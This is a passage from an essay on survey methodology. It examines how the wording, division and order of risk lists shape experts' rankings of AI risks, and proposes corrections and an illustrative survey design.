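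Open questions may work least well when they ask about the future. Silber and colleagues asked Germans why they were not voting in the 2013 federal election. Before the election, 30.4% of those who planned not to vote blamed the selfishness of politicians and parties, and 10.0% mentioned circumstances such as illness or lack of time. Afterwards, in a separate sample of people who had not voted, the figures were 10.5% and 26.5%. The open answers also matched people's answers to related closed questions better after the election than before. People seem to rely more on general stories when they explain something that has not happened yet, and this would apply to any answer about AI in 2030.

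### Interviews by AI

A good interviewer can get more from an open question by asking people to explain vague answers. The economists Haaland, Roth and colleagues (2026) review how researchers use open questions to find out why people do puzzling things, such as never investing in the stock market. Human interviewers are expensive, so researchers have begun to use AI systems as interviewers.

*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to five versions of a survey about immigration and tariffs. One group answered only closed questions. Another also wrote an answer to a fixed follow-up, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" The other three talked with an AI interviewer, which was supposed to ask at most three further questions. One of these groups had the conversation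 before the closed questions, one after them, and one instead of them.

People who talked with the AI wrote more than twice as many words as those who got the fixed follow-up. They also gave more reasons, about 0.75 more on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. On average, a given reason came up in 24% of the AI interviews, compared with 14% of replies to the fixed follow-up. In surveys that count how many experts volunteer each AI risk, an expert may worry about a risk she doesn't mention, and one more question might bring it out.

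Adding the AI interview before the closed questions raised the median completion time from under 7 minutes to 14.5 minutes. Satisfaction hardly changed, and among the people who commented on the AI interviewer, far more praised it than criticised it.

The interviews also changed some answers to the closed questions. People who talked to the AI first were more favourable to letting undocumented immigrants stay, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, but the interview had no such effect on views of tariffs. People who answered the closed questions both before and after the interview were more likely to change their answers than those who had no interview, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 on tariffs, and their new answers were slightly more extreme on average. An AI interview about one risk might therefore raise or lower the score an expert gives it afterwards.

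Some AI interviewers also sort answers into categories during the conversation. In a 2025 experiment with 1,800 people, Barari and colleagues found that they sorted answers moderately well, but people tended to agree with the category the chatbot suggested even when it was wrong. Such a system can influence answers the way a list does, even though respondents never see the whole list.

### The person who groups the answers

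Researchers have to group open answers before they can count them, which means making a list. Silber and colleagues sorted answers into 38 reasons for not voting and then combined these into five, one of which was "others". If they had kept all 38, no single reason could have reached the 45% they report for dissatisfaction with the political system unless it accounted for nearly all of that category.

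People sometimes group the same things differently. When Pew Research Center classified its 92 open questions by length, difficulty and political content, three researchers sorted each question using agreed rules. They had three categories to choose from, yet all three researchers chose the same one only about half the time. They were sorting questions rather than answers, but grouping experts' worries about AI is unlikely to be easier.

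Software doesn't remove the problem. Austin and colleagues repeatedly asked a language model to summarise the main reasons people gave in their interviews. The summaries listed a median of seven reasons, with a range of 1 to 16. In one run, the model rated family and humanitarian concerns as very common among people who supported letting undocumented immigrants stay, and the lack of a criminal record as only moderately common. When the model instead labelled the answers one by one, 13.5% of supporters mentioned family and humanitarian concerns and 48.6% mentioned criminal records. Only four of the 300 labels checked were clearly wrong. The model was good at finding reasons and sorting individual answers, but poor at estimating how common each reason was.

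Open questions still have a clear advantage, because if the organisers keep the original answers, other researchers can group them differently and see whether the ranking changes. Nobody can regroup the answers of the 57 people who ticked "weapons and cyberattacks" in the MIT survey.

### AI risks in people's own words

In 2025 Pew asked Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common theme, in about a quarter of the answers, was that AI weakens human skills and connections between people. The MIT list has a category for overreliance on AI, but overreliance is not one of the four risks named in the EU Code. The comparison is loose, because Pew questioned ordinary people and the MIT researchers questioned specialists. But it suggests that a widespread concern can have little place in the lists companies have to follow.

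Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger have asked people to write stories instead of answering questions. In a study published in 2024, 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators wrote scenarios about how generative AI could harm the news environment, and the researchers compared what the three groups expected. In another study, 106 Americans wrote short fiction about how personal chatbots might affect individuals and society, for better or worse, and explained why these effects mattered to them. The effects people imagined differed with their backgrounds and attitudes to AI.

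A story can show how a harm comes about, which a label such as "misinformation" does not. It can also connect several risks. For example, a character may lose a job to a chatbot, turn to another chatbot for company, and then believe the false news it gives them. These events would fall under at least three headings on the MIT list.

However, these studies can't be used to rank risks. The samples were small, and a risk may appear in many stories because it makes a good plot. The instructions also guided the writers, since participants in the news study were asked for negative effects in one field. And the researchers sorted the stories into themes, so they still made the final list.

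### Lists written by AI

AI systems can produce many more possible risks than a panel would have time to write. Buçinca and colleagues (2023) built a tool called AHA! that combines common AI failures with the people they might affect and describes each combination in a short, unfinished story. Crowd workers and a language model completed the stories by describing harms, producing 4,113 across five uses of AI. Together they came up with more varied harms than either did alone.

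Nine professionals who work on responsible AI said the tool showed them harms they would not have thought of. They also pointed out that people could have trouble reviewing the harms instead of thinking them up. At a minute each, one person would need about 69 hours to read all 4,113. The stories also came from a fixed set of failures and groups of people, so the tool's designers still influenced which harms could appear.

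Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) gave GPT-4 an existing taxonomy of the effects of generative AI on the media and had it write scenarios with and without a European rule that requires transparency about AI. Then 234 people rated the scenarios for severity, plausibility and other qualities. The raters thought the rule would help with harms to jobs and well-being but do little for security or social cohesion. Fröhling and colleagues (2026) similarly used AI agents to supply a broad range of risks and experts to judge them.

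This division fits what Austin and colleagues found about language models, which were better at listing reasons than at estimating how common they were. The resulting list still isn't neutral, because language models learn from published text. If that text mentions discrimination far more often than AI welfare, the models may well do the same. An organiser who uses an AI system to check a taxonomy for gaps may find few, because the system was probably trained on the same frameworks.

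### An open round before a closed one

Researchers can also combine the two formats by starting with an open round and using the answers to build a list for a closed one. Pew Research Center sometimes asks the open question in a pilot study, then offers the most common answers as options in the main survey. Singer and Couper (2017), in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*, recommend adding the open question to an earlier survey of a random sample of the same population. This costs little and reaches a wider range of people than a few interviews would. They also pass on Schuman's suggestion to talk to groups with extreme views on both sides before writing the options.

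Experts have to answer the open question before they see the list. Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire design* warns that people who have just answered closed questions are much more likely to mention the same ideas in an open one. If an organiser shows experts 24 risks and then asks what is missing, their answers will mostly be ideas the list prompted.

Schuman and Presser tested the combined design on their question about work. When they wrote a new list based on people's answers to the open version, the two formats gave more similar results. Some differences remained, probably because reading an option is still easier than thinking of it.

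A Delphi study traditionally starts without a list, and experts use the first round to write down the issues that they will later score. Saeri and colleagues started with the existing MIT taxonomy instead, which saved the experts a round of work.

An open round needs enough people to catch rarer concerns. Suppose 2% of experts would name a particular risk unprompted. With 50 experts, the chance that at least one names it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. With 150 experts, it is 95%. If the closed round then offered only the most common answers, as pollsters often do, it would leave that risk out.

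Salganik and Karen Levy designed a format that avoids a fixed cut between the two rounds. In a "wiki survey", people see two ideas at a time and choose the better one, and they can add their own ideas at any point for others to vote on. New York City's Mayor's Office used one in 2010 to collect ideas for a greener city. The survey started with 25 ideas, and over about four months 1,436 people cast 31,893 votes and suggested 464 more ideas. Participants had suggested eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas.

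The official ideas did better than that result implies. They took 20% of the top ten places, but the Mayor's Office's 25 ideas would have made up only 5% of the pool if it had approved all 464 suggestions, or about 10% if it had approved half. This calculation is not in Salganik's account. Officials' ideas were on average at least as likely as participants' ideas to reach the top ten, and participants supplied most of the winners because they supplied so many ideas. An AI survey on this model could begin with the 24 MIT risks and let experts add others, which would collect votes in the same survey. But the organisers would still have to decide whether "AI-designed viruses" is a new risk or a duplicate of "weapons and cyberattacks". In New York, the Mayor's Office approved each idea before anyone could vote on it.

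## Ways of asking that reduce the effect of the list

An organiser who starts from a list can still reduce its influence on the answers, or at least measure it. Some methods change only the order of the items or who sees which version. Others change the task, such as by asking experts to compare risks instead of scoring them. No single method limits the effects of all four features of a list, which are what it includes, how finely it divides the possibilities, the numbers that come with it and its wording, so an organiser who wants to limit them all has to combine several.

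### Random order and random versions

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) describes a survey in which experts and American voters judged how likely and how harmful 18 AI risks were. Each person saw the risks in random order, one to a page. Random order gives every risk the same chance of appearing first, which is the favoured position, and separate pages make it harder to score one risk by looking at its neighbours. Both changes are easy to make in an online form, but they don't change which risks are listed, how the risks are divided or how they are worded.

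Organisers can also show each person a random part of a longer list. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports a survey in which each respondent judged 15 of 71 short statements about AI, such as "AI creates many jobs", to limit fatigue. This approach would ease the problem that made Saeri and colleagues keep their 24 categories broad. If 272 experts each rated 10 risks from a finer list of 48, each risk would get about 57 ratings. That is more than environmental harm got in the MIT survey, though each expert's random selection would have to come from risks they know something about.

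A split-ballot experiment gives different lists to random groups of experts, which measures the list's effect but doesn't remove it. Splitting the sample also makes the estimates less precise. With 136 experts on each list and a risk that about a quarter of them choose, the two groups' shares have to differ by about 10 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Averaging the two groups' answers gives a compromise between the two lists, which may be no closer to what the experts believe.

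### Two lists and a correction

If partition dependence follows the formula p = w(1/n) + (1 − w)s, two lists are enough to estimate both w, the weight on the equal share, and s, the probability experts would state if the list had no influence. Suppose one group spreads 100 points over five severity levels and gives "catastrophic" 12 on average. Another group gets ten levels, with the same definition of "catastrophic" but nine finer levels below it instead of four, and gives it 8. These figures are invented. The equal shares are 20% and 10%, so:

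12% = w × 20% + (1 − w)s

8% = w × 10% + (1 − w)s

Subtracting one equation from the other removes s and leaves 4% = w × 10%, so w = 0.4 and s = (12% − 0.4 × 20%) / 0.6 = 6.7%. The corrected figure is lower than both stated ones because both lists raised the estimate of a rare event. Averaging the two groups would have given 10%, which is further from 6.7% than the ten-level group's 8%.

The correction assumes that w and s are the same in both groups. Random assignment makes the people similar, but the lists could still break the assumption. The nine finer levels might remind some experts of moderate harms they had overlooked, giving them a good reason to move points there. Such a reminder could lower the figure from 12% to 8% without any pull towards equal shares. The formula would still give w = 0.4 and adjust the answer to 6.7%, a probability the experts did not hold before or after the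 reminder.

The calculation also assumes that experts consider every level possible. Experts who are sure that AI will do real damage may rule out the lowest two levels on either list, which changes the equal shares to 1/3 and 1/8. The same answers then give w = 0.19 and s = 6.9%. In this example, the estimate of w halves but s hardly changes, so s would be the safer figure to publish.

Chance is a bigger problem. The interval that Saeri and colleagues published for false information implies that experts' answers had a standard deviation of about 20 points. With 40 experts on each list, the difference between the two averages would be uncertain by about nine points either way, so a difference of four could easily be due to chance. An organiser would have to pool the answers for many risks and assume that w is similar for all of them, although the experiments on knowledge suggest that w is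 larger for unfamiliar subjects.

### Interior additivity

Clemen and Ulu, in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, base a correction on a related property of their model. If an expert judges every event against its opposite, the equal share is always 50% and each stated probability is w/2 + (1 − w)s. The w/2 cancels out when the analyst subtracts one answer from another. Under the model, widening an event by a particular piece therefore raises its stated probability by the same amount, whatever the original event was. Clemen and Ulu call this interior additivity. It fails when the original event is impossible or the widened one is certain.

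Take an invented expert with a w of 0.3 who answers three yes-or-no questions about a risk.

| Level of harm by 2030 | Belief | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 5% | 18.5% |
| Severe or catastrophic | 25% | 32.5% |
| Severe but not catastrophic | 20% | 29% |

Subtracting the first answer from the next gives 14% for "severe but not catastrophic", while the direct question gave 29%. The 15-point gap is w/2, so w is 0.3, and dividing 14% by 1 − w, or 0.7, recovers the belief of 20%. Clemen and Ulu call their evidence that such a correction works preliminary. They developed it for continuous quantities. Severity levels are closer to those than a list of 24 separate risks is, because the levels run in order from mild to extreme.

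A weakness of the three questions is that an expert who has just answered 18.5% and 32.5% may subtract and write 14% for the last one. The analyst would then conclude that w is zero. The project report behind the paper by Prava and colleagues, which Grantome hosts, calls this logical carryover.

To correct for partition dependence and carryover, Prava and colleagues asked several questions that divided the same quantity differently. They then estimated how much weight people gave to their own belief, to an equal split across the options, and to their earlier answers. They found both biases for most questions and most people, using answers from students and from a wider group in an online survey. The order of the questions, and whether they shared a page, affected the size of the biases. Careful arrangement did not eliminate them, so the researchers also recommend a statistical correction.

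Analysts can also correct experts' estimates using questions whose answers they know. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) describes training a model on experts' past estimates and the true values, then using it to adjust new estimates. The Grantome project did this for estimates of buildings' thermal performance, where experts' ranges had been too narrow. Organisers could try it with estimates of yearly losses from online fraud, but there are no true values to train on for AI systems that seize power.

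### Letting experts choose the divisions

An organiser can avoid supplying ranges by having people supply the numbers. Instead of estimating the chance that an outcome falls between 80 and 85, people give the number it has a 5% chance of staying at or below, then do the same for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared the two formats with 1,147 people who forecast quantities such as the rouble's exchange rate. They scored each person's accuracy in two surveys, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.58 when people supplied the numbers and 0.26 when they filled in probabilities for fixed ranges.

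Experts can also be asked to give a number for a fixed probability. For example, an expert could name the number of deaths from AI by 2030 that she is 95% sure the world won't exceed. This format makes it easier to spot good forecasters, but that doesn't show that people forecast better with it. Some forecasters gave numbers that fell as the percentages rose, which is contradictory. The format also can't measure harms that have no number, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Changing from fixed years to fixed probabilities moved AI researchers' forecasts by 17 years.

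*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that when people give a lowest and highest probability instead of a single figure, their ranges still lean towards the equal share. Some people, though, give wider ranges when the division suggested by the question differs from the logical one.

*Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* offers a way to combine estimates from experts who prefer to divide a problem in their own ways, and warns that forcing a common division on them could make their estimates less informative. For example, a virologist might separate natural pathogens from engineered ones, while a security analyst separates governments from criminals. *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* gives a method for experts who judge only the events they feel able to judge and whose probabilities may contradict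 each other. This method was competitive with rival methods in tests on real forecasts. Both approaches need someone to work out how one expert's events relate to another's, which is harder for "loss of control" than for a range of temperatures.

### Pairwise and best-worst choices

In a pairwise survey, an expert sees two risks, picks the more worrying one, and moves on to another pair. Experts can't give every risk the same score, and no dollar thresholds anchor their answers. The analyst combines everyone's votes, so no expert has to judge all 276 pairs of MIT risks.

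Best-worst scaling, which Louviere and Woodworth proposed in 1991, uses larger sets. The expert usually sees four risks and picks the most and the least worrying. These two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, all except the one between the two middle risks. A simple score for each risk takes the number of times experts chose it as most worrying, subtracts the number of times they chose it as least worrying, and divides the result by the number of times it appeared. *Top-Rank-Focused Adaptive Vote Collection for the Evaluation of Domain-Specific Semantic Models* (2020), a paper on ranking pairs of words by similarity, favors comparing two items at a time because larger sets make each vote harder and give researchers less control over which items are compared.

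For pairwise votes, Salganik and Levy define an item's score as the estimated chance, on a scale from 0 to 100, that it beats a randomly chosen item for a randomly chosen respondent. Their website uses a quick version:

score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

A risk with 30 wins and 10 losses scores 74, and a new one without votes scores 50. This method gives someone who casts 100 votes 100 times the influence of someone who casts one, and it counts a win over a weak item as much as a win over a strong one. Salganik and Levy's own analysis uses a statistical model that estimates how much each respondent values each item. The model takes hours to run, though in two case studies its scores had a correlation of about 0.95 with those from the simpler, faster method.

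Pairwise votes reduce the problem that top-three picks have, where splitting a popular risk divides its supporters. Each part still meets every other risk separately. But a score is an average over the opponents on the list, so changing the opponents can change the order. Suppose experts voted like this (the figures are invented):

| Pair | Share who pick the first risk |
|---|---|
| Weapons or power centralisation | 40% |
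| Weapons or false information | 75% |
| Power centralisation or false information | 60% |

Power centralisation ranks first, winning 60% of its votes on average, against 57.5% for weapons. If the organiser then splits false information into "false news" and "false advice", and each does as well in the votes as the whole did, weapons win 40% of votes against power centralisation and 75% against each of the two new items. Their average rises to (40 + 75 + 75) / 3 = 63.3%, which puts them ahead of power centralisation, still at 60%, although 60% of experts still find power centralisation more worrying than weapons. Organisers can expose such reversals by publishing the results for each pair of leading risks next to the overall scores.

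Merging risks into one item can also change the results, because experts who fear either cyberattacks or biological weapons can all vote for an item that covers both. Pairwise votes can show that experts fear weapons more than fraud, but not whether they put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% or 20%. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) points out that pairwise comparisons may not be useful when respondents could give several options equal weight and a scale would measure their answers more accurately.

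### Surveys that respondents extend

Items missing from the list need a different remedy, such as a wiki survey, in which respondents vote between pairs of items and can add their own. In New York's survey on a greener city, the Mayor's Office started with 25 ideas and approved 244 that respondents suggested, so its own ideas made up 9% of the final 269.

The OECD ran a similar survey on education in 2010. Its 1,668 respondents voted on a pool that grew to 285 ideas, and seven of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from respondents. In both surveys, respondents' ideas scored lower on average than the organisers' ideas, but their scores varied more, which helped the best of them rank among the highest.

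The website shows pairs with few votes more often so that ideas added late can catch up. People who voted early never see these ideas, so the statistical model has to estimate how they would have judged them.

An organiser who lets a panel of experts add to the list would have to limit the number of additions, because the panel would cast too few votes to score a very long list precisely. People in New York cast about 22 votes each on average. If 272 experts did the same, each of 24 risks would appear in about 500 votes, but each of 269 items would appear in only about 45, leaving its score uncertain by roughly 15 points either way.

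Respondents' wording can also affect the result. New York's winning idea called for a ban on fracking to keep the city's drinking water clean. The Mayor's Office told the researchers it would have written about protecting the watershed. Some of the idea's popularity may have come from its blunter wording. In a survey on AI risk, "an AI-designed plague" could beat the official item on weapons for the same reason.

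### One risk at a time, or in stages

An organiser can ask separately whether each risk will cause a catastrophe by 2030. Each question then has two options, yes and no, so adding or splitting other risks does not change the equal share. However, that share is 50%, far above the probability of any rare event. An expert who believes the chance is 2% and has a w of 0.1 would state 6.8% on a yes-or-no question, 3.8% on a list of five options and 2.8% on a list of ten.

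Answers to a question and its opposite can add up to 100%, as 6.8% and 93.2% do, and still have this bias, so checking their sum would not expose it. When outcomes exclude each other, like the four possible outcomes for the heart patient in Tel Aviv, an analyst can scale separate answers down until they total 100%. AI risks can all happen together, so their probabilities don't have to total 100%, and this correction doesn't work for them.

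Experts tend to give an area more weight when a list divides it into more risks. A survey can counter this by asking in two stages. Experts first divide 100 points among the seven broad areas of the MIT taxonomy according to how much each area concerns them, then divide each area's points among its risks, so the number of risks in an area cannot affect its total.

Staging makes the headings matter more, though. Experts who split their points equally on a flat list would give each of the 24 risks 4.2 points. If they split equally in stages, each area would get 14.3 points. Each of the two misinformation risks would then get 7.1 points, three times the 2.4 points for each of the six socioeconomic risks. Real experts would not split their points equally, but the example shows that staging would favour risks in small areas. An organiser who can't justify the headings could give half the panel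 the flat list and compare the results.

### Private estimates before discussion

Other people's answers can also act as anchors. Delphi studies limit this by collecting private answers before anyone sees the group's. The IDEA protocol, named after the steps "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", does the same and adds more discussion:

1. Each expert studies the questions and privately gives a lowest, a highest and a best estimate.
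2. The experts see one another's anonymous answers and discuss the evidence and what the questions mean.
3. Each expert privately gives a new estimate.
4. The organiser averages the estimates, so the experts do not have to agree.

*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* used the protocol to judge whether scientific findings would hold up, and describes it as meant to limit anchoring, overconfidence and domination by a few group members.

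In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef that the researchers could later check, such as water temperatures and the number of coral-eating starfish on a particular reef. The average of a group's answers was almost always more accurate than the individuals' answers, and discussion improved the estimates further.

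It also caught mistakes. One participant corrected a prediction of 60 starfish per two-minute survey to 0.6, and the true figure was 0.14. Two questions proved ambiguous even though the agencies that collect the data had reviewed them.

The exercise took about five weeks, and 18 of the 76 participants dropped out before the final estimates. Because participants typed in their own numbers, the exercise could not show whether discussion reduces the effect of a fixed set of options. AI experts would also lack the kind of measurements that reef ecologists can look up.

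Feedback from earlier rounds can also anchor experts' judgments. In *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned*, Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026) warn that Delphi panellists may rely too much on early results, that seeing the majority's view can push dissenters towards it even when everyone is anonymous, and that organisers' own views can affect which statements survive from round to round. They want studies to report lasting disagreement as carefully as agreement. In a survey like MIT's, which fills in experts' earlier answers for them, organisers could also publish the private first-round scores beside the final ones, so readers can see how far the group moved.

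How much agreement a Delphi study finds also depends on its scale. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* cites a comparison in which a nine-point scale produced the most consensus and a five-point scale the least.

Feedback doesn't help experts score a risk that the form left out, so some organisers first ask the panel to suggest the items. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025) used the IDEA protocol this way with 33 specialists to find problems with military AI that enhances soldiers' abilities. After the organisers merged duplicates, the panel had 62 issues to score. Twenty of the specialists then met, voted on which issues overlapped and settled on a final list of 12.

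The organisers still decided how specific an issue had to be. They told participants not to submit general topics, such as research on artificial general intelligence, so someone with a broad worry had to choose one part of it. They grouped the 12 published issues by how soon each might matter, but did not rank them, to avoid a false sense of precision.

### Warnings and training

The simplest remedy would be to warn experts about partition dependence before they answer. Direct tests of such a warning are hard to find, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. Students in the car experiment still gave "other problems" too small a share after researchers told them that their diagram was probably incomplete. The MBA students whose estimates for the NASDAQ doubled with a different list had already studied probability and decision trees. But nobody had warned either group about partition dependence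 itself.

Familiarity with the options seems to help more. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that people with more experience distinguishing the options were less affected by how they were grouped, as were people with stronger preferences. This suggests giving experts time to study a description of each risk, as the Carnegie Mellon method does with its summary sheets. However, the experiments compared people who already differed in experience and did not train anyone. They also tested how people divide money and choose between goods, not how they estimate probabilities.

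A warning could also do harm. An expert who hears that people tend to give equal shares might lower every figure near 20%, including those she had good reasons for. Organisers could test this by giving the warning to a random half of the panel.

Hemming and colleagues found no clear link between participants' professional or personal backgrounds and the accuracy of their first estimates, so choosing better experts is not an easy substitute for changing how they are asked.

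### A survey of 272 experts on 24 risks

The following design is illustrative and does not come from any study. It uses a panel the size of MIT's and the same 24 risks.

1. Before seeing any list, each expert writes down up to three AI risks that worry them most.
2. The organisers assign the experts at random to four groups of 68. Each expert picks a top three from a list in random order. The four lists differ only in how they treat two pairs of risks.
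3. Each expert scores up to six risks from their own fields, chosen at random, by spreading 100 points over a severity scale. A random half of each group gets five levels and the other half gets ten, with the same definition of "catastrophic".
4. The organisers sort the written answers from the first step and add up to 12 risks that the list had missed. A few weeks later, before seeing any results, each expert makes 12 best-worst choices among sets of four from the longer list.
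5. The experts then see the group's scores and reasons and may revise their own scores. The organisers publish both versions.

| Group | Disinformation and loss of consensus reality | Cyberattacks and weapons | Items on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Separate | Together | 24 |
| B | Together | Together | 23 |
| C | Separate | Separate | 25 |
| D | Together | Separate | 24 |

The organisers compare groups A and C with groups B and D to measure the effect of merging the information risks, and groups A and B with groups C and D to measure the effect of splitting cyberattacks from weapons. Every expert counts in both comparisons, so each comparison has 136 people on either side. The organisers could detect a difference of about 10 percentage points or more. Merging the information risks should have a larger effect than that, since the MIT percentages imply a rise from 22.1% to about 39% if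 experts' choices of the two risks were unrelated.

The severity scores are used to estimate w. Six ratings from each expert would give an average of 68 per risk, or 34 for each scale. If w were the same for every risk and all the ratings were independent, the estimate would be accurate to about 0.2 either way. In practice it would be less accurate, because each expert contributes several ratings, but it would still be accurate enough to distinguish a w of 0.4 from zero, though not 0.1 from 0.2. If the estimated w were near zero, the organisers could publish the scores unchanged; otherwise, they could publish corrected scores alongside the originals.

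The whole task would take 60 to 90 entries, compared with about 380 for an MIT panellist who knew ten of the risks. It is shorter because it drops the questions about vulnerability and responsibility, and one of the two scenarios. A fifth of the experts left over the MIT study's three rounds. If the same share left before the best-worst choices, each of up to 36 risks would still appear about 285 times.

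The ranking should show each risk's position on every list. The table below uses the MIT percentages to show what the organisers might publish. It assumes that choosing one information risk was unrelated to choosing the other, and that the people who chose weapons and cyberattacks would have split evenly between the two if they had been listed separately.

| Risk | List A | List B | List C | List D | Range |
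|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 2nd | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | 1st to 3rd |
| Information risks (highest item) | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | 1st | 1st to 3rd |
| Dangerous capabilities | Joint 4th | 4th | Joint 3rd | 3rd | 3rd to 4th |
| Weapons or cyberattacks (highest item) | 1st | 2nd | 5th or lower | 4th or lower | 1st to 5th or lower |

On these assumptions, the risk that came first in the MIT survey has the widest range, and power centralisation never drops below third. Three different risks come first in the table, depending on the list.

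With real data, some of the movement in ranks would be due to chance. In a group of 68, a share of 25% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and the five most popular MIT risks were within about five points of each other. The organisers should also repeatedly draw 68 answers at random, with replacement, from a single group and publish how far the ranks move when the list stays the same. If the ranks move about as much within one list as they do between lists, the survey does not show a clear effect of the list.

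The design varies only two of the many boundaries on the list, and the organisers choose which two. Everyone reads the same definitions, so any effect of their wording is present in every group. The severity scale would still treat a loss of $100 billion as equal to a million deaths. Experts who are unusually worried about AI may still be more likely to volunteer. A risk that is neither on the list nor in anyone's written answers gets no score.

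The comparison also can't show which list is right. *How Many Alternatives* (2009) questions the assumption that there is a single complete way to divide up the possibilities, and considers letting the decision-maker's preferences guide the choice. A health ministry planning its vaccine stocks has good reason to use a list that separates biological weapons from cyberattacks. A finance ministry setting one budget for security against hostile states may prefer a list that combines them.
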